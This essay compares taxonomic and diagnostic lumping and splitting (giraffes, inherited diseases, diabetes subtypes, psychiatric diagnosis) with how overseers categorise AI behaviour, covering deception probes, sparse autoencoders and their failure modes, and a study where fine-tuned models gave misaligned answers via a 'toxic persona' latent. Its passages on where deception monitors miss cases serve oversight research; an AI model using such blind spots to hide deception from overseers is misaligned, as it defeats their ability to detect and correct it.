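A U.S. proposal to protect giraffes splits them into groups to assess extinction risk but lumps them together to enforce the law. In *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing the Giraffe* (2024), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list the three northern subspecies as endangered and the reticulated and Masai giraffes as threatened. It found that southern giraffes did not qualify on the basis of extinction risk, but proposed to treat them as threatened anyway because they look like the others, and a trader could otherwise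 pass off parts of a protected giraffe as southern. Physicians do something similar when they keep *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, separate from *E. coli*, although its DNA places it within that species.

A classification can also split at one level and lump at another. The 2016 proposal to split giraffes into four species merged Rothschild's giraffe, then rated endangered, into the Nubian giraffe. Bercovitch and colleagues warned that the merger would remove the endangered rating.

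### Groups defined by what their members lack

Some categories are broad because nobody knows where else to put their members. Carl Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century founder of modern taxonomy, used *Vermes* ("worms") for many kinds of animals without backbones. Biologists later used Protista for organisms with complex cells that weren't animals, plants or fungi. Taxonomists call such a category a catch-all or wastebasket group.

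Cladists, who classify organisms strictly by descent, accept only groups that contain an ancestor and all its descendants. Catch-all groups fail this test because the absence of a trait is poor evidence of shared ancestry. The old order Insectivora held many small insect-eating mammals, including hedgehogs, moles and the tenrecs of Madagascar. DNA later showed that tenrecs are more closely related to elephants than to hedgehogs. An elephant's genes would therefore have predicted a tenrec's better than a hedgehog's would, even though the old group put tenrecs with hedgehogs. Taxonomists kept hedgehogs, moles and shrews together under a new name and moved the tenrecs elsewhere.

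A catch-all group can still be useful as a temporary category, especially for incomplete fossils, as long as people don't draw conclusions from membership in it. Overseers often use a catch-all group without noticing. A deception probe learns to separate deceptive examples from everything else, which may include honest answers, fiction, guesses and mistakes. All these have in common is that nobody labelled them deceptive. This helps explain the false alarms on fiction that Natarajan and colleagues reported, since training a probe on honest and deceptive statements doesn't ensure that it will classify fiction correctly.

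### One disease that became several, and two that became one

Physicians can sometimes test a grouping more directly than taxonomists can. The geneticist Victor McKusick applied the terms to nosology, the classification of diseases, in *On lumpers and splitters, or the nosology of genetic disease* (1969). One faulty gene can affect the eyes, heart and skeleton at once, so there can be reason to merge conditions that look unrelated. Physicians also have a reason to split a condition when faults in different genes produce almost the same illness.

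A family of rare childhood diseases illustrates both lumping and splitting. Physicians once used the name "gargoylism" for an illness with coarse facial features, stiff joints and an enlarged liver. They later separated Hunter syndrome, which affects almost only boys and leaves the cornea clear, from Hurler syndrome, which affects both sexes and clouds it. In both syndromes, certain long sugar chains build up inside the patient's cells because the cells fail to break them down.

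In 1968 Fratantoni, Hall and Neufeld grew cells from patients with the two syndromes in the same dish, and the build-up fell to nearly normal levels in both kinds of cell. Each kind released something the other lacked, so physicians had been right to split gargoylism into two syndromes. The two substances were later identified as different enzymes.

Scheie syndrome seemed to be another separate disease. Like Hurler syndrome, it causes stiff joints and a cloudy cornea, but patients usually have normal intelligence and can live for decades, whereas children with untreated Hurler syndrome usually die before age ten. McKusick had classified the two as different types. In 1970 Wiesmann and Neufeld mixed Scheie cells with Hurler cells, and neither corrected the other's defect, because both lack the same enzyme. Physicians now regard the two syndromes as the mild and severe ends of one disease,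 mucopolysaccharidosis type I.

Although the cause was shared, physicians still needed to know how severe a patient's disease was to choose a treatment. Young children with the severe form often receive a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, which can protect the brain, while patients with milder forms usually receive infusions of the missing enzyme. The solution was to keep a single disease with a range of severity, so researchers can study one cause and physicians can match treatment to severity.

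### Written rules for merging and dividing

Geneticists now have written rules for such decisions. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US-funded programme that evaluates the evidence linking genes to diseases, needed them because databases often list several diseases for one gene. Thaxton and colleagues published its guidance in 2022 as *Lumping versus splitting*. Reviewers first check whether other experts have described the conditions as separate diseases. They then compare three things:

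- Molecular mechanism: do the variants harm the body in the same way, for instance by disabling a protein?
- Inheritance: does one faulty copy of the gene cause the condition, or does it take two?
- Signs and symptoms: do patients fall into distinct groups, or do they form a continuous range?

Clear differences between conditions are a reason to split them. If relatives have the same variant but different symptoms, that is a reason to merge the conditions, because the same cause evidently produces the different symptoms. By these rules, Hurler and Scheie syndromes belong together. They involve the same gene, the same enzyme deficiency and the same inheritance pattern, and many patients fall between the two extremes.

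Variants of the gene *RET* are worth splitting by their effect on its protein. Those that make the protein overactive cause an inherited cancer syndrome, while those that disable it can cause Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Surgeons may remove the thyroid for the first condition and operate on the bowel for the second. The division isn't perfect, because a few variants can cause both diseases.

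ClinGen's rules require reviewers to state the reasons for a decision, something the early DNA studies of giraffes did not always do. Reviewers still have to judge how large a difference must be to justify a split. The rules also work only when the gene is known, and most common diseases have no single causal gene.

### Five kinds of diabetes, or a few measurements

Ahlqvist and colleagues (2018) tried to divide diabetes into subtypes without knowing its causes in advance. They used six measurements from 8,980 newly diagnosed Swedish adults: age, body mass index, average blood sugar, insulin production, insulin resistance, and antibodies that signal an immune attack on insulin-producing cells. Patients with the antibodies formed one group, and an algorithm sorted the rest into four groups with similar measurements.

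| Group | Share of patients | Main characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6% | Antibodies, low insulin production |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 18% | Low insulin production without antibodies |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15% | Weak response to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 22% | Obesity without strong resistance to insulin |
| Mild age-related | 39% | Older at diagnosis |

Similar groups appeared in other Scandinavian patients, and outcomes differed between the groups. Insulin-resistant patients had the highest risk of kidney disease, and insulin-deficient patients had the most early eye damage. The groups could therefore help predict complications, even though the algorithm had not used complications to form them.

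Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether the groups predicted outcomes better than the measurements physicians already have. They found similar groups in data from two large drug trials. But age at diagnosis predicted worsening blood sugar about as well as the groups did, and an initial kidney function test predicted later kidney disease better. A model based on sex, age, body mass index and blood sugar also better predicted which drug would work for a patient.

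Dividing a continuous measurement into groups always discards something, but the loss can be small. Suppose patients are spread evenly between the ages of 40 and 80, and some risk rises steadily with age. With $k$ age groups of equal width, the share of the variation in risk that the groups preserve is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

Two groups preserve 75% of the variation and four preserve 94%, so the number of diabetes groups is probably not the main problem. The algorithm formed the groups from several measurements at once, without regard to any particular outcome, so patients of very different ages can end up in the same group. Groups that predict many outcomes reasonably well can still predict each outcome less well than the measurement most closely related to that outcome.

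Supporters of the groups can reply that a physician may prefer one label to a separate formula for every outcome, and that a label may help researchers find a cause. However, weight and blood sugar change with time and treatment, so a patient could move to another group even if the underlying cause stayed the same.

Physicians have divided diabetes more successfully where they found a mechanism. Some babies develop diabetes because a variant in the gene *KCNJ11* holds open a channel in their insulin-producing cells, which stops the cells from releasing insulin. Drugs called sulfonylureas close the channel. When Pearson and colleagues (2006) gave them to 49 patients with such variants, 44 were able to stop injecting insulin. This category explains the illness, changes the treatment and doesn't depend on a patient's current weight. Few disease categories meet all three criteria so well. Specialists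 who classify lymphomas, for example, have had to weigh causes against outcomes.

### Choosing a grain for deception

Overseers can use the same criteria to decide whether "deception" should be one category or several. Natarajan and colleagues' 16 kinds of deception fell into four clusters based on how probes scored. This is closer to sorting giraffes by their coats than to finding a shared enzyme. The clusters would be more convincing if they reappeared with other prompts and models, as the four giraffe groups appeared in both skulls and DNA.

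Researchers could run a rough counterpart of the cell-mixing experiment on a language model by finding the direction associated with white lies, removing it from the activations, and checking whether the model still commits forgery. If both kinds of deception stopped and the model's other abilities were unharmed, the two would probably share a mechanism. If only white lies stopped, researchers would have a reason to split them. If neither stopped, the test would be inconclusive, because a probe can find a direction that the model barely uses, as Ghosh's truth probes did.

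Better prediction is a weaker reason to split a category than it first appears. Specialised deception probes did better when researchers picked the best one for each dataset in hindsight, but an overseer monitoring a new situation wouldn't know which probe to choose. A difference in treatment is a clearer reason to split. The lender's assistant needs separate categories for wrong fees and omitted fees because they require different repairs, even if both turn out to have the same cause inside the model.

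Each division also leaves fewer examples per category. If a detector catches 80% of deceptive replies in a test with 400 examples, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Dividing those examples equally among 16 kinds of deception leaves 25 per kind, and the margin for a kind with the same catch rate grows to about 16 points. The overseer could then easily mistake chance variation for a real difference between kinds. A similar choice arises with methods that learn their categories from the model, since a larger dictionary may split one broad latent into several narrow ones.

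Merging narrow labels is easier than dividing broad ones. An overseer who records "omitted a fee" and "stated a wrong fee" can combine them later, but one who records only "misleading" has to reread every transcript to separate them. It therefore makes sense to label examples finely and merge the labels for training or reporting when the finer divisions don't improve prediction or change what anyone does. For a property that varies by degree, as severity does in mucopolysaccharidosis, the overseer can also keep the detector's numerical score and set a cutoff only when a decision requires one.

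## Taking the categories from the model: sparse autoencoders

An overseer who labels examples of deception has already decided that deception is worth looking for, no matter how detailed the labels are. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to avoid that decision, because they learn a dictionary of categories from a model's activations and people name the categories afterwards. Whether this works depends on how much of the dictionary comes from the model rather than from the method that produced it.

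### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

Single neurons are usually poor units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, but this causes little interference if only a few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover each feature's direction.

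It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes one number for each latent:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires on a token if its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that fired:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, usually fixed at length 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following loss small:

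$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents fire at once. Some newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and let only the $k$ strongest latents fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small activations, which contain 768 numbers each. In the largest dictionary, an average of about 44 latents fired per token.

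Nobody chooses the categories, but the loss affects which ones appear. Suppose an activation contains a property with strength $a$, whose direction is at right angles to all the others. The loss is lowest when the property's latent fires at $z = a - \lambda/2$, which minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a property of strength 0.5 is recorded as 0.4, and one of strength 0.08 is not recorded at all. The cutoff is the same for dangerous and trivial properties, so a faint trace of something dangerous would also go unrecorded.

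### Where human words come back in

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which the latent fires strongly and others on which it doesn't, and ask it to describe what the first group has in common. They then test how well a model can use the description to predict where the latent fires. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested descriptions on 100 texts where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

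The overseer therefore chooses words only after the autoencoder has found the latents, and leaves much of that choice to another language model. A latent may pick out a set of inputs that no short English description fits, but the naming step will still produce a short description for it.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this mismatch measurable by treating both a human concept and a latent as sets of inputs. A latent detects "tiger" if it fires on every tiger, even if it also fires on cars. It separates "tiger" only if it fires on tigers and nothing else. Naming latents can therefore fail when several latents cover one human concept, or when one latent covers several concepts. A latent that fires on tigers and some cars may be responding to a shared pattern that people have never named, even though it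 seems to mix two concepts when described in human vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what combinations of latents can identify. In an SAE with the ReLU rule above, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. If an overseer requires several latents to fire together, the activations that qualify form a region without holes or dents. A human concept whose examples surround those of another can't be separated from it by such a requirement, however many latents the dictionary has.

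A good description score also doesn't show that training the SAE uncovered the model's categories. Shi, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the directions in some SAEs close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. People can evidently find sensible names for latents that training has barely changed.

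### Dictionary size sets the grain

People choose how many latents a dictionary will have, and that number affects how finely it divides its subject. Researchers at Anthropic found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, resembles a taxonomist's split, but it results from enlarging the dictionary rather than from a new observation about the model.

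Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only divided the categories of smaller ones, because an overseer could merge the pieces again. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768. Some latents were near-copies or finer versions of existing ones, and adding them made the rebuilt activations less accurate because the same information was then counted twice. Others reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Judged by how similar their directions were to those in the smaller dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 were in this second group. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

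Small dictionaries therefore have poor coverage, but large ones can learn combinations of concepts instead of the separate concepts the model represents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so two fire for a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler latents describe the model better.

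Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real model by training a second SAE on the directions of a first. Its 2,304 units were used to rebuild the directions of 49,152 latents, with about four units for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

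Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They conclude that no single dictionary size provides such a set, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. The evidence against completeness is strong, since the error in the rebuilt activations fell by only 58% even after a 128-fold increase in size. The evidence against indivisibility is weaker, because the second SAE accounted for just 55% of the variation in the directions and was subject to the same pressure towards sparsity as the first. Einstein's direction can be rebuilt from "science" and "Germany", but this doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with those parts.

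### A general latent that misses specific cases

Feature absorption, a related fault, is harder to notice than splitting, which at least leaves pieces that an overseer can see. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead.

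The model still represented the first letter of "short", but the latent for that word had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature. Chanin and colleagues found that the "short" latent's direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but on this word the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

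The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $p$ be the direction for the general feature (the parent) and $c$ the direction for the specific one (the child), both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The word "short" has both features, so its activation is $p + c$. Two separate latents can rebuild this exactly by each firing at 1, for a total of 2. A single latent can also rebuild it exactly, if its direction is the merged one:

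$$m = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\; m = p + c$$

The merged latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The error is zero in both cases, but merging has the lower penalty, so training favours it. The parent latent must then not fire on "short". Its encoder can do this by computing $p - c$, which is 1 when only the parent feature is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are.

| Word | Separate latents | With absorption |
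|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | "Starts with S" fires at 1 | "Starts with S" fires at 1 |
| "Short" | "Starts with S" fires at 1, "short" at 1 | "Starts with S" is silent, merged latent fires at 1.41 |
| Total for four other words and "short" | 6 | 5.41 |

The argument requires that the child feature never occurs without the parent, as is true of "short" and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and it was more common in larger or sparser dictionaries.

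This could easily mislead an overseer. Suppose an SAE for the lender's assistant has a latent that people have named "false statement", and wrong fees are common enough to have a latent of their own. The general latent might fire on every kind of false statement except wrong fees. Someone who checked its name by reading the texts on which it fired most strongly would find only false statements, because absorption causes misses, not false alarms. To find the misses, the overseer would need an independent set of statements labelled as false, and those labels rely on the kind of human category that the SAE was meant to replace. Chanin and colleagues used a supervised probe to find where the latent should have fired, and none of the SAE latents matched the probe at identifying first letters.

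### Two runs, two dictionaries

A dictionary also depends on the random numbers that fill an SAE before training, which are generated from a starting value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to get the closest overall match, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted two latents as shared if they were paired both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

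Dictionaries with about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent it was matched with in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and was described as firing on single characters inside longer words. An overseer with only that other dictionary would have had no latent for those citations and no sign that one was missing.

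How much SAEs disagree depends on how they are designed and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the sparsity penalty described above, found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that penalty than with the TopK rule, more after longer training, and less with larger dictionaries.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. Across many models and types of SAE, the latents that reappeared with other seeds accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Those that didn't reappear had little effect individually and mostly fired on rare details of wording. As a group, they also occupied much the same region of the activation space from one run to the next. Two runs can describe the same region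 with different sets of directions.

That is reassuring for understanding a model's typical behaviour, but less so for catching rare failures, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens contributes little to average performance, whatever it represents. Even when a region is stable, the overseer still has to decide which directions within it to name as categories.

### When two latents count as the same

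The percentages above depend on what "shared" means. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares latents by their directions, the inputs on which they fire, and their effects on the model's output. These measures can give opposite results, because two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles.

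Splitting shows why a simple threshold can mislead. Suppose a latent in one dictionary becomes two in another. Both have the original direction, but each fires on only some of the original inputs. Let $h_j$ be the original latent's value on an input and $h_k$ the value of one of the pieces. The similarity of their firing patterns is

$$\rho = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\; E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. The average squared value of a latent is its energy. Wherever the piece fires it equals the original, so $E[h_j h_k]$ is just the piece's own energy. If the piece has a share $s$ of the original's energy, the formula reduces to

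$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s}} = \sqrt{s}$$

A 64/36 split therefore gives similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.7, a researcher would count the first piece as the same feature as the original and the second as a new one, although together they reproduce the original exactly. If the latent had split into three equal pieces, each would have a similarity of 0.58, and the original would seem to have disappeared. Every piece would have a similarity of 1 if the researcher compared directions instead.

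Suvorikova and colleagues instead calculate how much of each latent's energy can be assigned to each latent in the other dictionary. In the idealised split, this correctly gives 64% and 36%. In a small model trained on children's stories, they compared two latents from different runs that both fired mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, nearly 99% of the first latent's energy was assigned to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's energy. The first latent's role is roughly a part of the second's, so neither "same" nor "different" describes the pair well. These shares depend on the texts used for the comparison, so two latents might correspond closely on one topic and less closely on another.

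In larger models, they found that the weakest latents, which together had only 10% of the total energy, contributed 28–40% of the disagreement between runs. This fits the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents have little effect individually.

### Repairs, and the case for atomic features

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption, a different penalty might prevent it. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds one computed over many tokens together. This penalty squares each latent's values on all the tokens, sums the squares and takes the square root, then adds up the results for all the latents.

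For the five words in the example above, the new penalty on separate latents is $\sqrt{5}$ for "starts with S", which fires on all five, plus 1 for "short", a total of 3.24. With absorption, it is 2 for the general latent, which fires on four words, plus 1.41 for the merged latent, a total of 3.41. The new penalty is therefore lower for separate latents, whereas the old one was lower for absorption. Jin and colleagues apply it only to latents with similar directions, so it doesn't push unrelated categories together. They report less splitting and absorption, with no loss of accuracy in rebuilding activations. Their mathematical guarantee holds under a condition that was met in 88% of the absorption cases they examined.

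*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns parents to latents during training, and a child can fire only if its parent does. But two latents can fire together without one representing a kind of the other. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", that also fired faintly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. The usual test, based on firing together, would have counted political parties as a kind of time. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

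Both repairs rely on an assumption about what good categories look like, as cladistics does. That may be reasonable, but it means researchers' ideas about categories shape training as well as naming.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the instability has been exaggerated and that models may have a single underlying set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from some large fixed set, and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer directions per activation, and that any smaller dictionary that rebuilds them exactly must use at least twice as many for some activations.

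An everyday comparison makes this plausible. Someone who sees the same tree beside the same pavement every morning could invent one word for the two together. The word would save effort until they had to describe a tree in a field, which would take an awkward phrase such as "tree-and-pavement without the pavement". Someone with more varied experience would do better with a separate word for each.

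The theory predicts that as dictionaries grow, they should recover more atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method that doesn't look for sparse combinations.

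They also predicted that general latents lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24–39% of the words in each of the other groups, which now had separate latents. In the largest dictionaries, a latent for the letter "a" reappeared alongside the specific ones. This temporary loss did not occur when more latents could fire at once in the smaller dictionaries, so splitting may largely result from too much sparsity.

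These results weaken the claim that dictionaries merely reflect arbitrary choices of size, and they fit the finding that common latents are the most stable. However, they come from embedding models, which summarise a whole text in one list of numbers, and activations inside a chatbot may behave differently. Nearly a third of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries also failed to persist. Even if the theory is right, rare atoms are the last to appear as dictionaries grow, so an overseer may need an enormous dictionary to find the category behind a rare failure.

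### Poor results on concepts people already had

An overseer may not need canonical units if the latents are useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes for concepts they could already name, a task that overseers care about. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained some probes on the latents of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and others directly on the model's activations.

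They expected the latents to help most when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, or when the test examples differed from the training examples. A probe that starts with meaningful categories should have less to learn. To make the comparison fair, they chose whichever of five ordinary methods did best on a validation set, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes gave no consistent gain. For wrong labels and unfamiliar examples, they compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and the ordinary probe did better on average.

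Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested it on sentences in another language. The eight latents that best distinguished the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. The probe did better on the sentences in the other language when it used only the most relevant latent. A probe can rely on a coincidence even when its inputs are meaningful, although meaningful inputs make the coincidence easier to spot.

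Wu and colleagues obtained similar results in *AxBench* (2025), which tests both detection and steering on 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including an ordinary linear probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. Prompting or fine-tuning a model also worked better than strengthening a latent for making it talk about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that SAE-based probes for harmful requests generalised less well than ordinary linear probes, and announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

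Some of the poor steering results may reflect badly chosen latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name latents, and their method performed nearly as well as a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark. This strengthens the case for using SAEs to steer models, but it doesn't help an overseer who hoped to avoid choosing concepts, because the benchmark starts from a list of them.

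### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that these tests set SAEs the wrong task. In each test, a person names a concept and the method has to detect or produce it. An SAE is at a disadvantage here because its latents only approximate the activation and lose some of the information that an ordinary probe can use. But an SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts to test, so unlike an ordinary probe, it can answer an open question such as "Which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline?"

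SAEs trained on particular collections of text produce candidate concepts that few people would think to list. The latents that Peng and colleagues describe include one for speeches that criticise Congress for inaction and another for people named Katie or Kathryn. The first might help to explain differences between political parties, and the second might reveal that a classifier has learned a coincidental pattern.

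Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept that might turn out to predict clicks. An SAE can therefore help with coverage by suggesting familiar concepts that are missing from an overseer's list. It is less clear that SAEs help with concepts that only the machine has, since a latent for such a concept would still have to go through the naming step.

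Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o in this way, looked for latents that fired more strongly afterwards, and steered the model with the most likely candidates. The latent that most influenced the bad behaviour fired on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better.

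An overseer checking a model fine-tuned on insecure code would probably have looked for concepts related to code or security, and might never have thought of a villain's voice. The steering results are better evidence than a good description, because they show that the direction affects what the model does. But the researchers already knew that the model misbehaved, so they knew which changes to look for among a very large number of latents. Like the algorithm that sorted patients into types of diabetes, an SAE forms its categories without regard to any particular outcome, so someone still has to work out which ones matter.

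The persona latent also suggests a way to combine SAEs and probes. Once an SAE has helped people find and describe a category, an overseer can collect labelled examples of it and train an ordinary probe. Judging by the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, the probe would probably detect the category at least as well as the SAE latent.

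## Psychiatric diagnosis: agreement on labels and what it did not secure

People have to label examples before they can train a probe, whether an overseer's categories come from a list or from a sparse autoencoder. They often check the labels by seeing whether two people working separately assign the same ones. Psychiatrists have relied heavily on this check since 1980, when they rewrote their diagnostic manual to make agreement easier. They hoped that once clinicians agreed on who had a disorder, researchers could find out what caused it.

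### Schizophrenia in New York and London

Around 1970, schizophrenia appeared to be about twice as common in the United States as in Britain. The US–UK Diagnostic Project found that much of the difference came from how psychiatrists diagnosed patients. Americans diagnosed schizophrenia far more often, while British psychiatrists were more likely to diagnose mood disorders, as Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues recount in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026). The disagreement affected treatment. Hyman (2010) points out in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* that lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia, so a patient with the wrong label could miss an effective drug.

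The American manual of the time, the second edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-II), described each disorder briefly and gave few rules for applying the descriptions. In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed a way to put diagnosis on firmer ground. A valid diagnosis, they argued, should have support from five kinds of evidence:

- Clinical description: what symptoms do patients have, and who gets them?
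- Laboratory studies: do tests find anything that patients share?
- Separation from other disorders: can clinicians tell which patients have something else?
- Follow-up: do patients still fit the diagnosis years later?
- Family studies: does the same disorder run in families?

Robins and Guze expected the five kinds of evidence to converge as knowledge accumulated. In 1980 few diagnoses had that much evidence behind them, so the team that wrote the third edition, DSM-III, first tried to get clinicians to agree on diagnoses. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* reports that the team hoped better reliability would later lead to validation. DSM-III replaced loose descriptions with checklists. The current checklist for major depression, for example, requires at least five of nine symptoms for at least two weeks.

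DSM-III also required six months of illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the transatlantic difference then largely disappeared. American psychiatrists had been counting short episodes as schizophrenia, while British psychiatrists had not. The rule also improved treatment, because some of those patients now received a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and could try lithium.

### Agreement beyond chance

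Raw agreement can be misleading when a label is rare, because two raters will agree on most patients just by saying "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

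Suppose two psychiatrists assess 100 patients for a disorder. Both diagnose it in 5 patients and rule it out in 85, and each diagnoses it in 5 patients whom the other does not. They agree on 90 patients, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Each diagnoses 10% of patients and rules out the disorder in 90%, so $p_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Of the 15 patients diagnosed by at least one psychiatrist, only 5 are diagnosed by both.

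Kappa also depends on how common the disorder is. If both had said yes to 45 patients and no to another 45, and each had said yes to 5 patients the other said no to, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Boberg and colleagues collected kappas from before and after DSM-III. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, and the statistician Joseph Fleiss published the earliest set in 1974, in a reanalysis of older studies. Helzer and colleagues published the next set in 1977. The others come from field trials, in which clinicians tried the DSM-III and DSM-5 checklists on patients.

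| Disorder | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41 (all mood disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all mood disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | 0.41 (all mood disorders) | 0.55 | 0.83 (all mood disorders) | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

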